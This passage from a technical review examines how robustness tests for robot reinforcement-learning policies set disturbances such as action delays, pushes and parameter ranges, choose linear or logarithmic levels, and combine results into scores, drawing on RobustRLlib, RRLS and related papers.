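Chen and colleagues test Hopper with a fixed delay of one step and with a delay of zero or one step, drawn for each episode. In the test that combines several disturbances, the delay is one or two steps. They also delay the observations, using three ranges with upper limits of 4, 8 and 16 milliseconds, and interpolate between recorded observations when the delay is shorter than a step.

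For a policy whose only input is its observations, a one-step observation delay and a one-step action delay have the same effect after the first few steps. Either way, the robot acts on what it observed one step (8 milliseconds) earlier. When both delays are present, they add up.

When actions are delayed, the robot applies each one in a later state than the one it was chosen for. If Hopper's torso is turning at 2 radians per second, it turns another 0.9 degrees during a one-step delay and 4.6 degrees during a five-step delay. The episode ends when the torso tilts about 11 degrees from upright, so the five-step delay takes up about 40% of that limit.

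The larger problem is that delay weakens damping. Consider a simple controller that keeps an upright body from tipping over:

θ̈(t) = α·θ(t) − K·θ(t−τ) − D·θ̇(t−τ)

Here θ is the tilt, τ is the delay, and α is the rate at which gravity amplifies the tilt. The controller pushes back in proportion to the tilt, with strength K, and to the speed of tilting, with strength D. For a short delay, the old tilt is approximately

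θ(t−τ) ≈ θ(t) − τ·θ̇(t)

Substituting the approximation θ(t − τ) ≈ θ(t) − τ·θ̇(t) into the K term produces an extra +Kτ·θ̇(t), which pushes the body in the direction it is already moving. This reduces the damping from D to about D − Kτ. With K = 100 and D = 2, the damping falls to 1.2 after one Hopper step of delay (0.008 s) and 0.4 after two. After three it is −0.4, and the swings grow until the body falls.

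The body may already be swinging back towards upright while the late command still corrects the earlier, larger tilt. The command then pushes the body past vertical, and the next correction is also late. A learned policy is more complicated than this controller but faces the same problem. Hopping adds another problem, because the command must change when the foot lands, and a foot descending at 2 metres per second travels 16 millimetres in one control step.

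An arm reaching slowly for a fixed target usually has more room for error than a balancing robot, since gravity does not steadily amplify its small mistakes. Chen and colleagues similarly report that delay in a balancing gait causes a fall, not just slower movement.

With a delay of k steps, the next state depends on a command issued k steps ago, so the full state must include all commands still waiting to be executed. Delay therefore cannot be written as a new P(s'|s,a) over the same states, as independent noise can. A policy that observes only the robot's current posture cannot take the waiting commands into account, although a policy with memory could, in principle, learn to do so.

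### Control periods of varying length

A busy computer may deliver commands at irregular intervals. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues lengthen each control period by a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution, then round the total to a whole number of simulator steps. The robot holds the same command throughout the period. In their test of Pusher, a task in which an arm pushes an object, the mean extra time varies randomly from episode to episode, between 2.5 and 20 milliseconds.

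Each Hopper command normally lasts 8 milliseconds, or four simulator steps of 2 milliseconds. An extra 4.5 milliseconds would bring the total to 12.5, which rounds to six steps, so the command would last 12 milliseconds. The extra time is never negative, so the disturbance makes control slower as well as less regular. A mean extra time of 20 milliseconds would make Hopper's average period 3.5 times as long, a far harsher change than the same extra time would cause for a robot that normally receives 20 commands per second.

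This test can also distort the score. If the reward code still divides the distance travelled by 8 milliseconds, a robot that moves at 2 metres per second for 12 milliseconds receives credit for 3 metres per second.

### Timed pushes

A push adds an external force to the equation of motion. The level of the perturbation depends on both the force and its duration, because the change in momentum equals one times the other. Chen and colleagues push Hopper's torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps out of every 250, forwards or backwards at random. Hopper weighs about 15 kilograms in the standard model, so the force is about 40 per cent of its weight. Each push lasts 96 milliseconds and delivers 5.8 newton-seconds, enough to change the robot's speed by 0.38 metres per second if it is in the air.

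The combined test applies 119 newtons for 10 steps out of every 625. The force is almost twice that of the weaker push but lasts for less time, and it changes the speed by about 0.63 metres per second, 1.65 times the change from the weaker push. The stronger pushes also come less often, at most twice in a 1,000-step episode, compared with four times for the weaker ones.

A push in mid-air shifts the landing point, while the same push during take-off may turn the torso over the foot. If pushes always begin at the same time step, they may hit a frozen policy at nearly the same point in its gait in every episode. The combined test avoids this by choosing the starting time at random. When the direction is random, some pushes can raise the score, because a forward push adds speed, which Hopper rewards as long as the robot stays upright.

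Chen and colleagues instead specify the push for the G1 as a velocity of 1 metre per second, applied in a random direction every five seconds. This makes pushes comparable between robots of different weight, but a heavier robot receives a proportionally larger impulse.

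## How perturbation ranges and levels are chosen

A policy that stays upright at every level of a test may have faced a 10 per cent change in gravity or a tenfold one. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how far the range extends, how it is divided into levels, and which levels the policy encountered in training. Testers usually choose round percentages or base the range on an earlier paper, known hardware properties or measurements on a real robot.

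### Round percentages

The simplest range extends by the same percentage above and below the nominal value. Chen and colleagues use this kind of range for Hopper and two other simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with levels 10 percentage points apart. These runners account for 144 of the 220 settings in their main comparison, counting the tests of online and offline methods separately. The table lists all the levels except those for adversarial actions, with × marking multiples of the nominal value.

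| Task | Quantity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runners | Gravity, morphology, gear (×) | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| Arm reaching for a target | Morphology (×) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| | Gear (×) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Ball in a U-shaped maze | Dry friction (N) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| | Gear (×) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
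| Ball in an open maze | Dry friction (N) | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| | Gear (×) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Racing car | Surface friction (×) | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| | Morphology (×) | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 and 1.8 |
| | Gear (×) | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| Hand opening a door | Latch friction (×) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Gear (×) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Lunar lander | Wind (N) | 5 and 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 and 30 |
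| | Gravity (×) | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.75 and 1.25 |
| | Engine power (×) | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.6 and 1.4 |

Perturbing parameters by set percentages is easy to repeat and requires no data about any robot, so the percentages give little indication of how wrong a simulator is likely to be. Gravity varies by only about half a per cent over the Earth's surface, so no simulator of a robot on Earth should have it wrong by 40 per cent. The friction between a foot and an unfamiliar floor, however, could easily be half or double the simulated value. Changing gravity by 40 per cent is still a useful stress test for a policy, but it does not represent a plausible modelling error.

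### Ranges from earlier papers

In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues give every robot two default uncertainty sets, each modelled on an earlier paper. One set follows the experiments with M2TD3, a version of TD3 that trains against an adversary that can choose the robot's physical parameters. This set has versions with one, two or three parameters. The table shows the largest version for each robot, expressed as multiples of the robot's nominal values.

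| Robot | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass, 0.30 to 9.1 | Front left leg mass, 0.25 to 75 | Front right leg mass, 0.17 to 50 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction, 0.25 to 10 | Torso mass, 0.02 to 1.1 | Back thigh mass, 0.07 to 2.0 |
| Hopper | Friction, 0.1 to 3.0 | Torso mass, 0.03 to 0.85 | Thigh mass, 0.03 to 1.02 |
| Humanoid standing up | Torso mass, 0.01 to 1.9 | Right foot mass, 0.06 to 2.8 | Left thigh mass, 0.02 to 1.8 |
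| Inverted pendulum | Pole mass, 0.20 to 6.3 | Cart mass, 0.11 to 1.2 | None |
| Walker | Friction, 0.14 to 5.7 | Torso mass, 0.03 to 1.4 | Thigh mass, 0.03 to 1.5 |

The ranges for Hopper's masses lie almost entirely below the nominal values. The torso range runs from 0.1 to 3.0 kilograms, which excludes the nominal value of 3.53 unless the paper contains a misprint. In every test of torso mass, a policy trained at nominal values therefore controls a torso at least 15 per cent lighter than the one it was trained with. Good results would show that the policy can handle a lighter Hopper, but not that it could carry a load.

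The other set follows the RARL paper and applies forces between −3 and 3 newtons to specific body parts, such as Hopper's foot. The limit is the same for every robot, although 3 newtons is 93 per cent of the weight of Ant's torso and 4 per cent of the weight of the humanoid's torso.

Reusing a range from an earlier paper makes new results comparable with old ones. It also makes it harder for developers to test only the changes that their method handles best. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) add a planning step to a trained policy so that it prepares for worse outcomes than its learned model predicts. To avoid cherry-picking, they vary torso mass and friction on Hopper, as Pinto and colleagues did in the RARL paper. The RARL paper has no such precedent for their second task, a two-jointed arm called Reacher, where they vary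 joint damping and gear ratio.

Researchers who perturb the same parameters as earlier work still have to choose the ranges. For example, torso mass could vary from 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal or from 0.03 to 0.85 times nominal, and a method could do well on one range and badly on the other.

### Ranges from hardware and robot logs

A range can also be based on the properties of a real machine. *APEX* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer of software that corrects a policy's commands before they reach the motor controller. The relevant experiment replays expert demonstrations of a peg-insertion task in simulation instead of running a learned policy, but its way of choosing levels would also suit a learned policy. The armature is set to seven evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.30 kg·m². Typical values for the Franka, a common research arm, run from 0.05 to 0.15 kg·m², so three levels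 lie within the typical range, one below it and three above.

This makes failures easier to interpret. A failure at 0.10 would be relevant to ordinary arms, while one at 0.30 would be relevant to an arm with twice the typical maximum. No real motor matches the lowest level, zero. In the same study, joint friction runs from 0 to 30 on the simulator's dimensionless scale, with no hardware range for comparison, so it is harder to tell which levels are realistic. Even a good hardware range may describe the variation between many joints or arms, which is probably larger than the uncertainty about one particular joint.

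Logs from the robot itself provide more specific values. Chen and colleagues test π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements). They fine-tune it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then vary eight factors in simulation. The robot's logs show an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Level 2 uses these values, so level 1 is milder than the real robot and levels 3 and 4 are harsher. At 60 commands per second, the delay is five control steps. The noise is about 1.1 degrees, enough to move the end of a half-metre limb by a centimetre.

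A single logged value doesn't show how much a quantity varies. If 83 milliseconds is the average delay, the robot regularly experiences longer ones, and level 3 may be part of normal operation. If it is close to the longest delay on record, level 2 is already a hard test. Robots also tend to log timing and joint angles, but not friction or limb mass. Engineers have to estimate those by fitting a model to the recorded movements, so the model's errors carry over into the estimates.

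### Linear and logarithmic spacing

Suppose a range runs from a to b and the tester wants to divide it into n steps. On a linear scale, the values are

x_i = a + i·(b − a)/n, for i = 0, 1, …, n

and neighbouring values differ by the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, they are

x_i = a·(b/a)^(i/n)

and each value is the same multiple of the one before.

The factors 0.6 and 1.4 are equally far from 1 on a linear scale, but 0.6 is the larger change as a ratio because it divides the parameter by 1.67. On a logarithmic scale, the counterpart of 1.4 is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The difference between the two scales is negligible at level 1, where the logarithmic counterpart of 1.1 is 0.91 instead of 0.9, but it grows with every level. Large changes also cannot be symmetric on a linear scale, since a parameter such as mass can rise by 200 per cent but cannot fall by more than 100.

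Whether linear or logarithmic spacing is better depends on how the parameter affects the robot. The load on Hopper's leg is proportional to gravity, so multiplying gravity by 0.6 or 1.4 changes the load by 40 per cent. The height of a jump from a given take-off speed is inversely proportional to gravity, so it rises by 67 per cent at 0.6 but falls by only 29 per cent at 1.4. With logarithmic levels of 0.6 and 1.67, load and jump height both change by a factor of 1.67 in each direction. Linear spacing makes more sense for quantities that add to something else, such as delays, offsets and wind. It is also the only option of the two when the range includes zero, as with armature.

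The spacing of the levels determines which conditions a test covers most. RRLS spaces its levels evenly, so ten values for Hopper's friction from 0.1 to 3.0 include three below the nominal 1.0 and seven above it. Logarithmic spacing would put seven below and three above. Since feet slip when friction is low, even spacing tests few of the values at which a walking policy is most likely to fail. The effect is stronger for the mass of Ant's front left leg, where ten evenly spaced values start at a quarter of nominal and then jump to 8.6 times nominal, with no moderate change between them.

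ODRL tests gravity and friction at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times their source values. On a logarithmic scale, halving and doubling are equal changes, but the tenfold decrease is larger than the fivefold increase.

Very wide ranges need a logarithmic scale. In a combined test on Pusher, Chen and colleagues draw joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times nominal. Logarithmic sampling puts 34 per cent of the values below nominal, whereas uniform sampling would put fewer than one in 1,800 there.

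The combined test on Hopper seems to use the logarithmic scale in a less obvious way. Chen and colleagues take the test's ranges from OmniH2O, a system for controlling humanoid robots remotely, which is also their source for the training ranges of the Unitree G1 policies.

| Quantity | G1 training range | Hopper test range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.38 to 1.06 |
| Link mass | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
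| Motor gains (G1) or gear (Hopper) | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.84 to 1.14 |

Every limit in the last column is the corresponding G1 limit raised to the power 0.6, which shrinks each range to 60 per cent of its width on a logarithmic scale. The conversion also changes the G1's friction limits from absolute coefficients to multiples of Hopper's nominal friction.

The Pusher ranges fit an exponent of 2.5. Raising 0.25 and 4 to that power gives 0.03 and 32, the limits for link mass, and raising 0.5 and 2 gives 0.18 and 5.7, the limits for gear. Chen and colleagues describe the limits in both tests as the reference system's own settings, so the rescaling is an inference from the numbers, but the pattern is too regular to be a coincidence. If the inference is right, the Hopper test is milder than the published system it imitates, and the Pusher test is far harsher.

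### Inside, at the edge of and beyond the training range

For the G1, Chen and colleagues define their test conditions relative to the training ranges. Of the 31 conditions, six lie inside those ranges, 18 lie on the boundary, five lie beyond it, and two use the nominal robot on flat and rough ground. The table shows the five beyond the boundary.

| Quantity | Training range | Test value |
|---|---|---|
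| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Link mass | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | 1.5 times nominal |
| Centre of mass of the base | Up to 0.1 m from nominal, in two directions | 0.15 m from nominal, in one direction |
| Torque noise | 10 per cent of the motor's limit | 20 per cent |
| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

They test the motor gains and the sideways pushes only up to the training limits.

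Values at the edge of a training range fall between seen and unseen conditions, because the range includes them but training rarely samples them. With uniform sampling, only 10 per cent of the G1's link masses lie within 0.03 of either limit.

How far a test goes beyond the training range also depends on the scale. On a linear scale, the friction test exceeds the range by 11 per cent of its width and the mass test by 33 per cent, so mass looks like the harder extrapolation. On a logarithmic scale, the figures are 41 per cent for friction and 23 per cent for mass, which reverses the order. The tests also extend each range on only one side. They include a heavier robot and a more slippery floor, but not a robot lighter than 0.7 times nominal or friction above 1.1. Chen and colleagues test both sides in a second task, where a Franka arm opens a drawer. The cabinet's mass, for example, ranges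 from 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal in training, and the tests use 0.6 and 1.4.

These categories apply only to policies that were trained in the ranges. Three of the five methods tested on the G1 were, but standard PPO and one other method were trained at nominal settings, so even the conditions "inside" the range are new to their policies.

A similar issue affects the runners. Domain-randomized SAC trains with gravity, morphology and gear drawn from 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal, so level 1 is at the edge of its range. Standard SAC trains only at 1.0. From level 2 onwards, every value is outside both methods' training ranges. At level 4, a factor of 1.4 is 0.3 above the randomized range's upper limit, which is one and a half times the range's width.

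Even level 2 may partly resemble conditions the randomized policy was trained on. Training varies the three parameters at the same time, so one episode can combine gravity of 1.1 with gear of 0.9. The robot's weight relative to its motor strength is then 1.1/0.9 = 1.22 times nominal, slightly more than gravity of 1.2 produces alone, although the robot's flight through the air differs between the two cases.

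In RRLS, the training and test ranges can coincide. Domain randomization and M2TD3 train on the same parameter set that Zouitine and colleagues use to build the tests, while standard TD3 trains only at the reference values. RARL trains against forces and does not train on the changed masses or friction. A comparison of these methods therefore partly measures the benefit of knowing the test range in advance. That advantage is fair if engineers would know the range in practice, but the result may not hold for changes outside it.

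Tuning can also fit a method to a test level that was never used in training. Herremans and colleagues leave the original training unchanged but adjust by hand the size of the disturbance that their planner guards against. They increase it until nominal performance collapses, tighten a limit on how far the planner relies on its learned model, and repeat until robustness stops improving. Measuring that improvement requires an altered environment, and if the same environment is used in the final test, the test levels have already influenced the method.

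### Equal levels and unequal difficulty

Changes of the same percentage can differ greatly in difficulty. Reducing the gear by 40 per cent, to 0.6, limits acceleration about as much as making every part of the robot 67 per cent heavier. Making the robot 40 per cent heavier would therefore be a milder test.

The differences between tasks are larger still. In RobustRLlib, level 1 means a 10 per cent change in gravity for the runners but twice the nominal latch friction for the hand opening a door. In the open maze, it means a gear of 0.4, a larger reduction than the runners face at level 4. An average over all tasks at level 1 therefore does not correspond to any single size of physical change. Methods can still be compared fairly on that average if they all face the same conditions, but a decline from one level to the next combines physical changes of very different sizes.

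Chen and colleagues number the levels by displacement from nominal. In every row of ratios, the absolute distance from 1 stays the same or grows from each level to the next. In eight of the table's rows, however, two values at equal distance are at different levels. For the racing car's surface friction, 1.2 is at level 2 and 0.8 at level 3, although both are 0.2 from nominal. Proportional change would explain this order, since 0.8 differs from nominal by a factor of 1.25. But for the car's morphology, 0.6 is at level 2 and 1.4 at level 3, so the larger proportional change comes first, and neither absolute distance nor proportional change explains the order in the whole table.

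The gear levels for the reaching arm cause a different problem. They are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2, in that order. The last is the furthest from the default in absolute terms but the smallest change as a ratio, and it makes the motors stronger instead of weaker. A policy's performance could therefore fall up to level 3 and recover at level 4, even if it varied smoothly with gear. Plotting performance against the actual gear value would avoid this.

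Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial actions have no natural order. A rule that opposes the policy's chosen action is level 1 in the U-shaped maze and level 4 in the open maze.

One solution is to define levels by their effect. The tester runs a reference policy over a fine sweep of each parameter and finds the values at which its mean return has fallen by, say, 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent. These values become the levels, so level 2 reduces the reference policy's return by the same percentage for gravity as for friction. The reference policy should not be among the policies being compared, because the procedure fixes its losses in advance.

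Levels defined by their effect on performance apply strictly only to the policy used to define them. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, test Hopper policies on changes to the robot's joints that they label easy, medium and hard, following earlier work by Lyu and colleagues. One policy lost 41 per cent of its nominal performance at the medium level and 72 per cent at the hard level, in line with the labels. Another policy, trained by the same method but with only a tenth of the data from the nominal robot, lost more at every level, so "medium" meant a different degree of difficulty for each policy.

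For some parameters, the procedure fails. In the armature sweep of Zhao and colleagues, direct replay succeeded in 20 to 23 per cent of attempts at every value, up to twice the typical maximum. A level that halved this success rate, if one exists, would lie far outside the realistic range. The low starting score adds to the difficulty, because a system that already fails four times in five leaves little room for a further drop. Physical ranges and effect-based levels serve different purposes, and a tester can report both by stating each level's physical value and how much the reference policy's performance falls at that value.

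### Checking that a level is solvable

A policy may fail at a hard level because no policy could succeed there, which simple mechanics can sometimes show. For example, if dry friction in the maze exceeds the motors' maximum force, the ball cannot start moving. Reducing the gear lowers that force, so a friction level solvable at full gear may be impossible at a gear of 0.1.

For a walking robot, such a calculation is rarely enough, and the tester can instead train a reference policy at the level in question. Let P₀ be the nominal environment, P₁ the changed one, π the frozen policy and π₁ the reference policy trained in P₁. The frozen policy's loss splits into two parts:

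J(π,P₀) − J(π,P₁) = [J(π,P₀) − J(π₁,P₁)] + [J(π₁,P₁) − J(π,P₁)]

The first bracket measures how far a specialist's score under the changed physics falls below the frozen policy's score under nominal physics. The second measures how far the frozen policy falls below that specialist under the changed physics. Suppose a frozen Hopper policy scores 3,000 points at nominal gravity and 1,200 under heavier gravity, where a specialist scores 2,000. Of the 1,800 points lost, 1,000 reflect the harder task and 800 reflect the policy's failure to adjust.

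Fixed reference scores do not separate these parts. Chen and colleagues scale each task's results between two fixed returns, which for Hopper are about −20 and 3,234 at every level. In the U-shaped maze, the upper reference is 5.5 goals in 300 steps, a maximum set by how fast the ball can move. Weaker motors or more friction may lower the true maximum, but the reference does not change, so a policy that performs as well as physically possible could still appear less robust.

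Running the check on Walker2d with five seeds at each of its 24 non-nominal settings for gravity, morphology and gear would require 120 training runs. Chen and colleagues report that one SAC run on that robot takes 1.6 hours, so the total would be 192 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A tester could avoid most of these runs by training reference policies only at the outermost values.

A reference policy's success proves that a level is solvable, but its failure doesn't prove the level is unsolvable, because the policy may simply have trained badly. Starting from a policy that works at the previous level and increasing the perturbation gradually reduces that risk. Success by any other system also proves the level is solvable, with no extra work. In the armature sweep of Zhao and colleagues, the corrected replay succeeded in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at every value, so the frequent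 failures of direct replay were not due to an impossible task.

Even a well-trained reference policy can set too high a standard, because it has to work at only one level and can specialise in it, for example by always pushing harder under heavy gravity. A frozen policy has to work at every level without receiving the level as input, and there may be no single policy that matches every reference policy at its own level.

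## Turning results at several levels into a robustness score

A graded test gives one mean return per level, and a large benchmark runs hundreds of levels across many tasks. To rank policies, researchers reduce these results to one or two summary numbers, and which policy ranks first can depend on the summary they choose.

### Scores for two invented policies

In this invented example, two policies are run on the same test, with returns rescaled so that 0 is very poor and 100 is very good. Under nominal dynamics and then at perturbation levels 1 to 4, policy A scores 100, 95, 80, 40 and 10, and policy B scores 80, 78, 72, 60 and 45.

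| Score | Calculation | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score at level 2 | Return on a fixed scale | How well does the policy do at this level? | 80 | 72 |
| Absolute drop at level 4 | Nominal score minus level 4 score | How many points does the change cost? | 90 | 35 |
| Retention at level 4 | Level 4 score divided by nominal score | What share of its nominal score does the policy keep? | 10% | 56% |
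| Mean of levels 1 and 2 | Sum divided by 2 | How well does it do under mild changes? | 87.5 | 75 |
| Mean of levels 1 to 4 | Sum divided by 4 | How well does it do over all the changes tested? | 56.25 | 63.75 |
| Worst case | Lowest score at any level | How badly can it do within the test? | 10 | 45 |
| Mean of the worst half | Mean of the two lowest levels | How well does it do when conditions are bad? | 25 | 52.5 |
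| Area under the curve | Area from nominal to level 4, divided by its width | How well does it do over the whole range, including between levels? | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| First level below 50 | Read off the curve | How large a change makes it unacceptable? | 3 | 4 |

B has the smaller drop and the higher retention at every level, yet A has the higher score at levels 1 and 2. Drop and retention measure how much a policy's score changes, not how high it is. A Hopper that stood still would retain 100 per cent of its score at almost any gravity, but that score would be poor. Reports of retention should therefore include the nominal score.

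The two curves cross between levels 2 and 3, so A has the higher mean over a short range of levels and B over a long one. A plain mean also weights all levels equally, as if they were equally likely. If an engineer expected levels 1 to 4 to occur with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, A would have the higher expected score, 71.0 against 69.3.

The area under the curve resembles the mean, but it includes the nominal score and depends on how the levels are spaced along the horizontal axis. In the table, the levels are one unit apart, and the policies have almost equal areas. If the levels were delays of 1, 2, 4 and 8 control steps and the tester plotted the scores against the delay itself, the hardest interval would make up half the range, and A's score would fall to 50.6 and B's to 62.0.

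The threshold matters just as much. With a threshold of 75 instead of 50, B fails first, at level 2, while A lasts until level 3. The best threshold comes from the task, such as the lowest speed at which a delivery robot is still useful. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) uses a threshold to choose the strength of its test. It tries adversarial action perturbations at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 and treats 0.5 as strong enough for Ant, because the mean return of policies trained on expert data falls below zero at that strength.

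Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction of results. It equals the ordinary mean when the fraction is 1 and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks. It is also the lowest mean that can result from giving bad outcomes more weight, with a limit on how much each weight can grow. For the worst half of four equally likely levels, no level's weight may more than double, so the lowest possible mean for A is ½·40 + ½·10 = 25. A policy with a high CVaR therefore keeps a high mean even if the assumed probabilities are moderately wrong. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property to train policies that tolerate modelling errors.

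Testers can take the worst fraction over levels, as in the table, or over episodes at a single level, which shows how bad the unlucky runs are. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) reports both mean and CVaR for a four-legged robot in eight altered environments. It compares standard PPO with five policies trained to maximise the mean of the worst 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of outcomes. With joint commands delayed by 50 milliseconds, the 5 per cent policy scored nearly twice as high as PPO on both measures. The most cautious policies also did best on rough terrain and under pushes, but there was a trade-off in four other environments, including one with altered friction. Training for bad outcomes can therefore also raise the average under altered physics, but not reliably.

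### Setting the zero point

A ratio such as retention makes sense only if zero means "no performance", which is often not true of raw returns. In the Pusher task, for example, returns are negative, so a policy whose return falls from −30 to −60 would have a retention of 200 per cent even though it got worse.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by normalising each task's mean return R between two fixed references:

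S = 100·(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For Pusher, R_min is −146.2, the return of a random policy, and R_max is −23.97, the return of a PPO policy under nominal conditions. On this scale, the same fall is from 95 to 71 points, a retention of 74 per cent. Scores can drop below 0 if a policy does worse than the random policy, or exceed 100 if it does better than the PPO reference.

The upper reference, scored as 100, is harder to reach in some tasks than in others. For the three runners and the hand opening a door, it is an expert policy's score. For the racing car it is the threshold at which the task counts as solved, for the reaching arm the highest possible reward, and for the lunar lander the nominal score of implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. A score of 90 therefore means "almost as good as an expert" in one task and "almost perfect" in another. These choices also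 affect the average over tasks, because an easier reference spreads the policies' scores further apart and gives that task more influence on the ranking.

### Worst case and average in RRLS

Zouitine and colleagues normalise scores against the methods they test. They report results for every robot in their suite except the inverted pendulum, and compare standard TD3 with four robust baselines built on it: domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP. An adversary chooses the physical parameters in M2TD3 and applies forces in RARL. In NR-MDP, the robot executes a weighted mix of the policy's action and an adversary's.

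Each method trains for five million steps with ten seeds and is then tested on the suite's evenly spaced grid over three parameters. The default grid has 1,000 environments per robot, according to the code repository of SuReLI, the research team behind the suite. Every trained policy runs for five episodes in each environment, or 50,000 episodes per method and robot on the default grid.

The table gives the raw returns, with the worst case first and the average over the grid second.

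| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid standing up | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
| Domain randomization | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 1,318 / 4,611 |
| RARL | 960 / 4,651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 360 / 2,493 |
| TD3 | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 64,577 / 100,533 | 114 / 2,965 |
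| NR-MDP | −745 / 4,198 | −819 / 1,389 | 6 / 340 | 48,318 / 92,972 | 16 / 1,501 |

To combine the robots, Zouitine and colleagues set TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 for each robot:

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

The mean worst-case scores are 1.00 for M2TD3, 0.52 for domain randomization, 0.33 for RARL, 0 for TD3 and −0.58 for NR-MDP. The mean scores for average performance over the grid are 1.68 for domain randomization, 1.00 for M2TD3, 0 for TD3, −0.30 for RARL and −0.58 for NR-MDP. Switching from the worst case to the average moves domain randomization ahead of M2TD3, and standard TD3 ahead of RARL.

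Ant shows the largest contrast. Domain randomization has the best average return there, 7,501, but its worst-case return is only 20, compared with 2,323 for M2TD3. Someone who cannot rule out the extreme leg masses in Ant's grid would choose M2TD3 despite its lower average.

On other robots, the worst-case ranking is less certain. Results vary widely between seeds, and M2TD3's lead over domain randomization clearly exceeds this noise only on Ant. On Hopper, the lead is 29 points, with a standard error of about 67. On HalfCheetah, domain randomization is ahead, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Domain randomization's advantage in average performance is better supported, with clear leads on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

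The normalised scores also hide how poorly all the methods perform in the worst case. On Hopper, a score of 1.00 is a return of 274, so the robot probably falls within about two seconds. For the humanoid, the difference between scores of 0 and 1 is 7,324 points, less than its standard error of about 9,300, so a full unit on the normalised scale may be pure noise.

A policy that scores well against one kind of disturbance may score poorly against another. When Zouitine and colleagues ran NR-MDP's Hopper policies against the adversary they had trained with, the policies collected 3,140 points, compared with 6 in the worst environment of the grid.

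### How RobustRLlib combines its tasks

Chen and colleagues first average a method's normalised scores over all perturbed settings of one factor, such as Hopper's gravity, then over the factors within a task, and finally over tasks, weighting each task equally. The benchmark groups tasks into four families (locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control), but the published rule has no separate step for averaging within or between families.

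Online methods, which train by interacting with the simulator, are tested on six tasks, and offline methods on another six. Each set includes three locomotion tasks, and every task counts equally, so locomotion makes up half the final score. A plain mean over all 110 settings would raise that share to 65 per cent, because the locomotion tasks have the most levels, and weighting each task family equally would lower it to 25 per cent. A method that is good only at locomotion could therefore rank quite differently under the three rules.

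The steps also give individual settings unequal weight. One gravity level on Hopper counts for 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/8, or 0.7 per cent of the online score. One gear level on the reaching arm counts for 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 2.1 per cent. A failure on the arm therefore lowers the score three times as much as an equally bad failure on Hopper.

The online and offline averages cover partly different tasks and levels, so a gap between an online and an offline method reflects both the quality of the methods and the difficulty of their tests. The score is also a mean over levels, so it cannot distinguish a policy like A from one like B. Chen and colleagues report the results for each level separately.

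### Training seeds, episodes and intervals

A mean return varies both between training runs and between episodes. With n training seeds and m test episodes per seed, the standard error of the mean is

√(σ_seed²/n + σ_episode²/(n·m))

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between policies and σ_episode the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Suppose these are 400 and 300 points. Five seeds with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 181. Ten times as many episodes would reduce it only to 179, but ten seeds with ten episodes each, the same total number of episodes, would reduce it to 130.

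Running more episodes measures the already trained policies more precisely, but it does not show how the results would vary with another training run. A common error is to treat the 100 episodes as 100 independent results, which in this example would give a standard error of 50, less than a third of the correct value.

Published error bars need similar care because they may show different quantities. Zouitine and colleagues report standard deviations over ten seeds, while the shaded bands in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* show one standard error over five runs. A standard deviation of 400 points between seeds would appear as ±400 in the first paper and ±179 in the second.

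Chen and colleagues pair the 20 episodes in each setting, so every policy faces the same starting postures and the same random draws. An unusually hard start lowers both policies' scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of their difference. With a standard deviation of 300 points per episode and a correlation of 0.6 between the policies' returns, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference over 20 episodes from 95 to 60. Pairing does not reduce the variation between training seeds, and it helps less once two policies have moved the robot into quite different positions.

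To attach uncertainty to their averages, Chen and colleagues use a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling its results:

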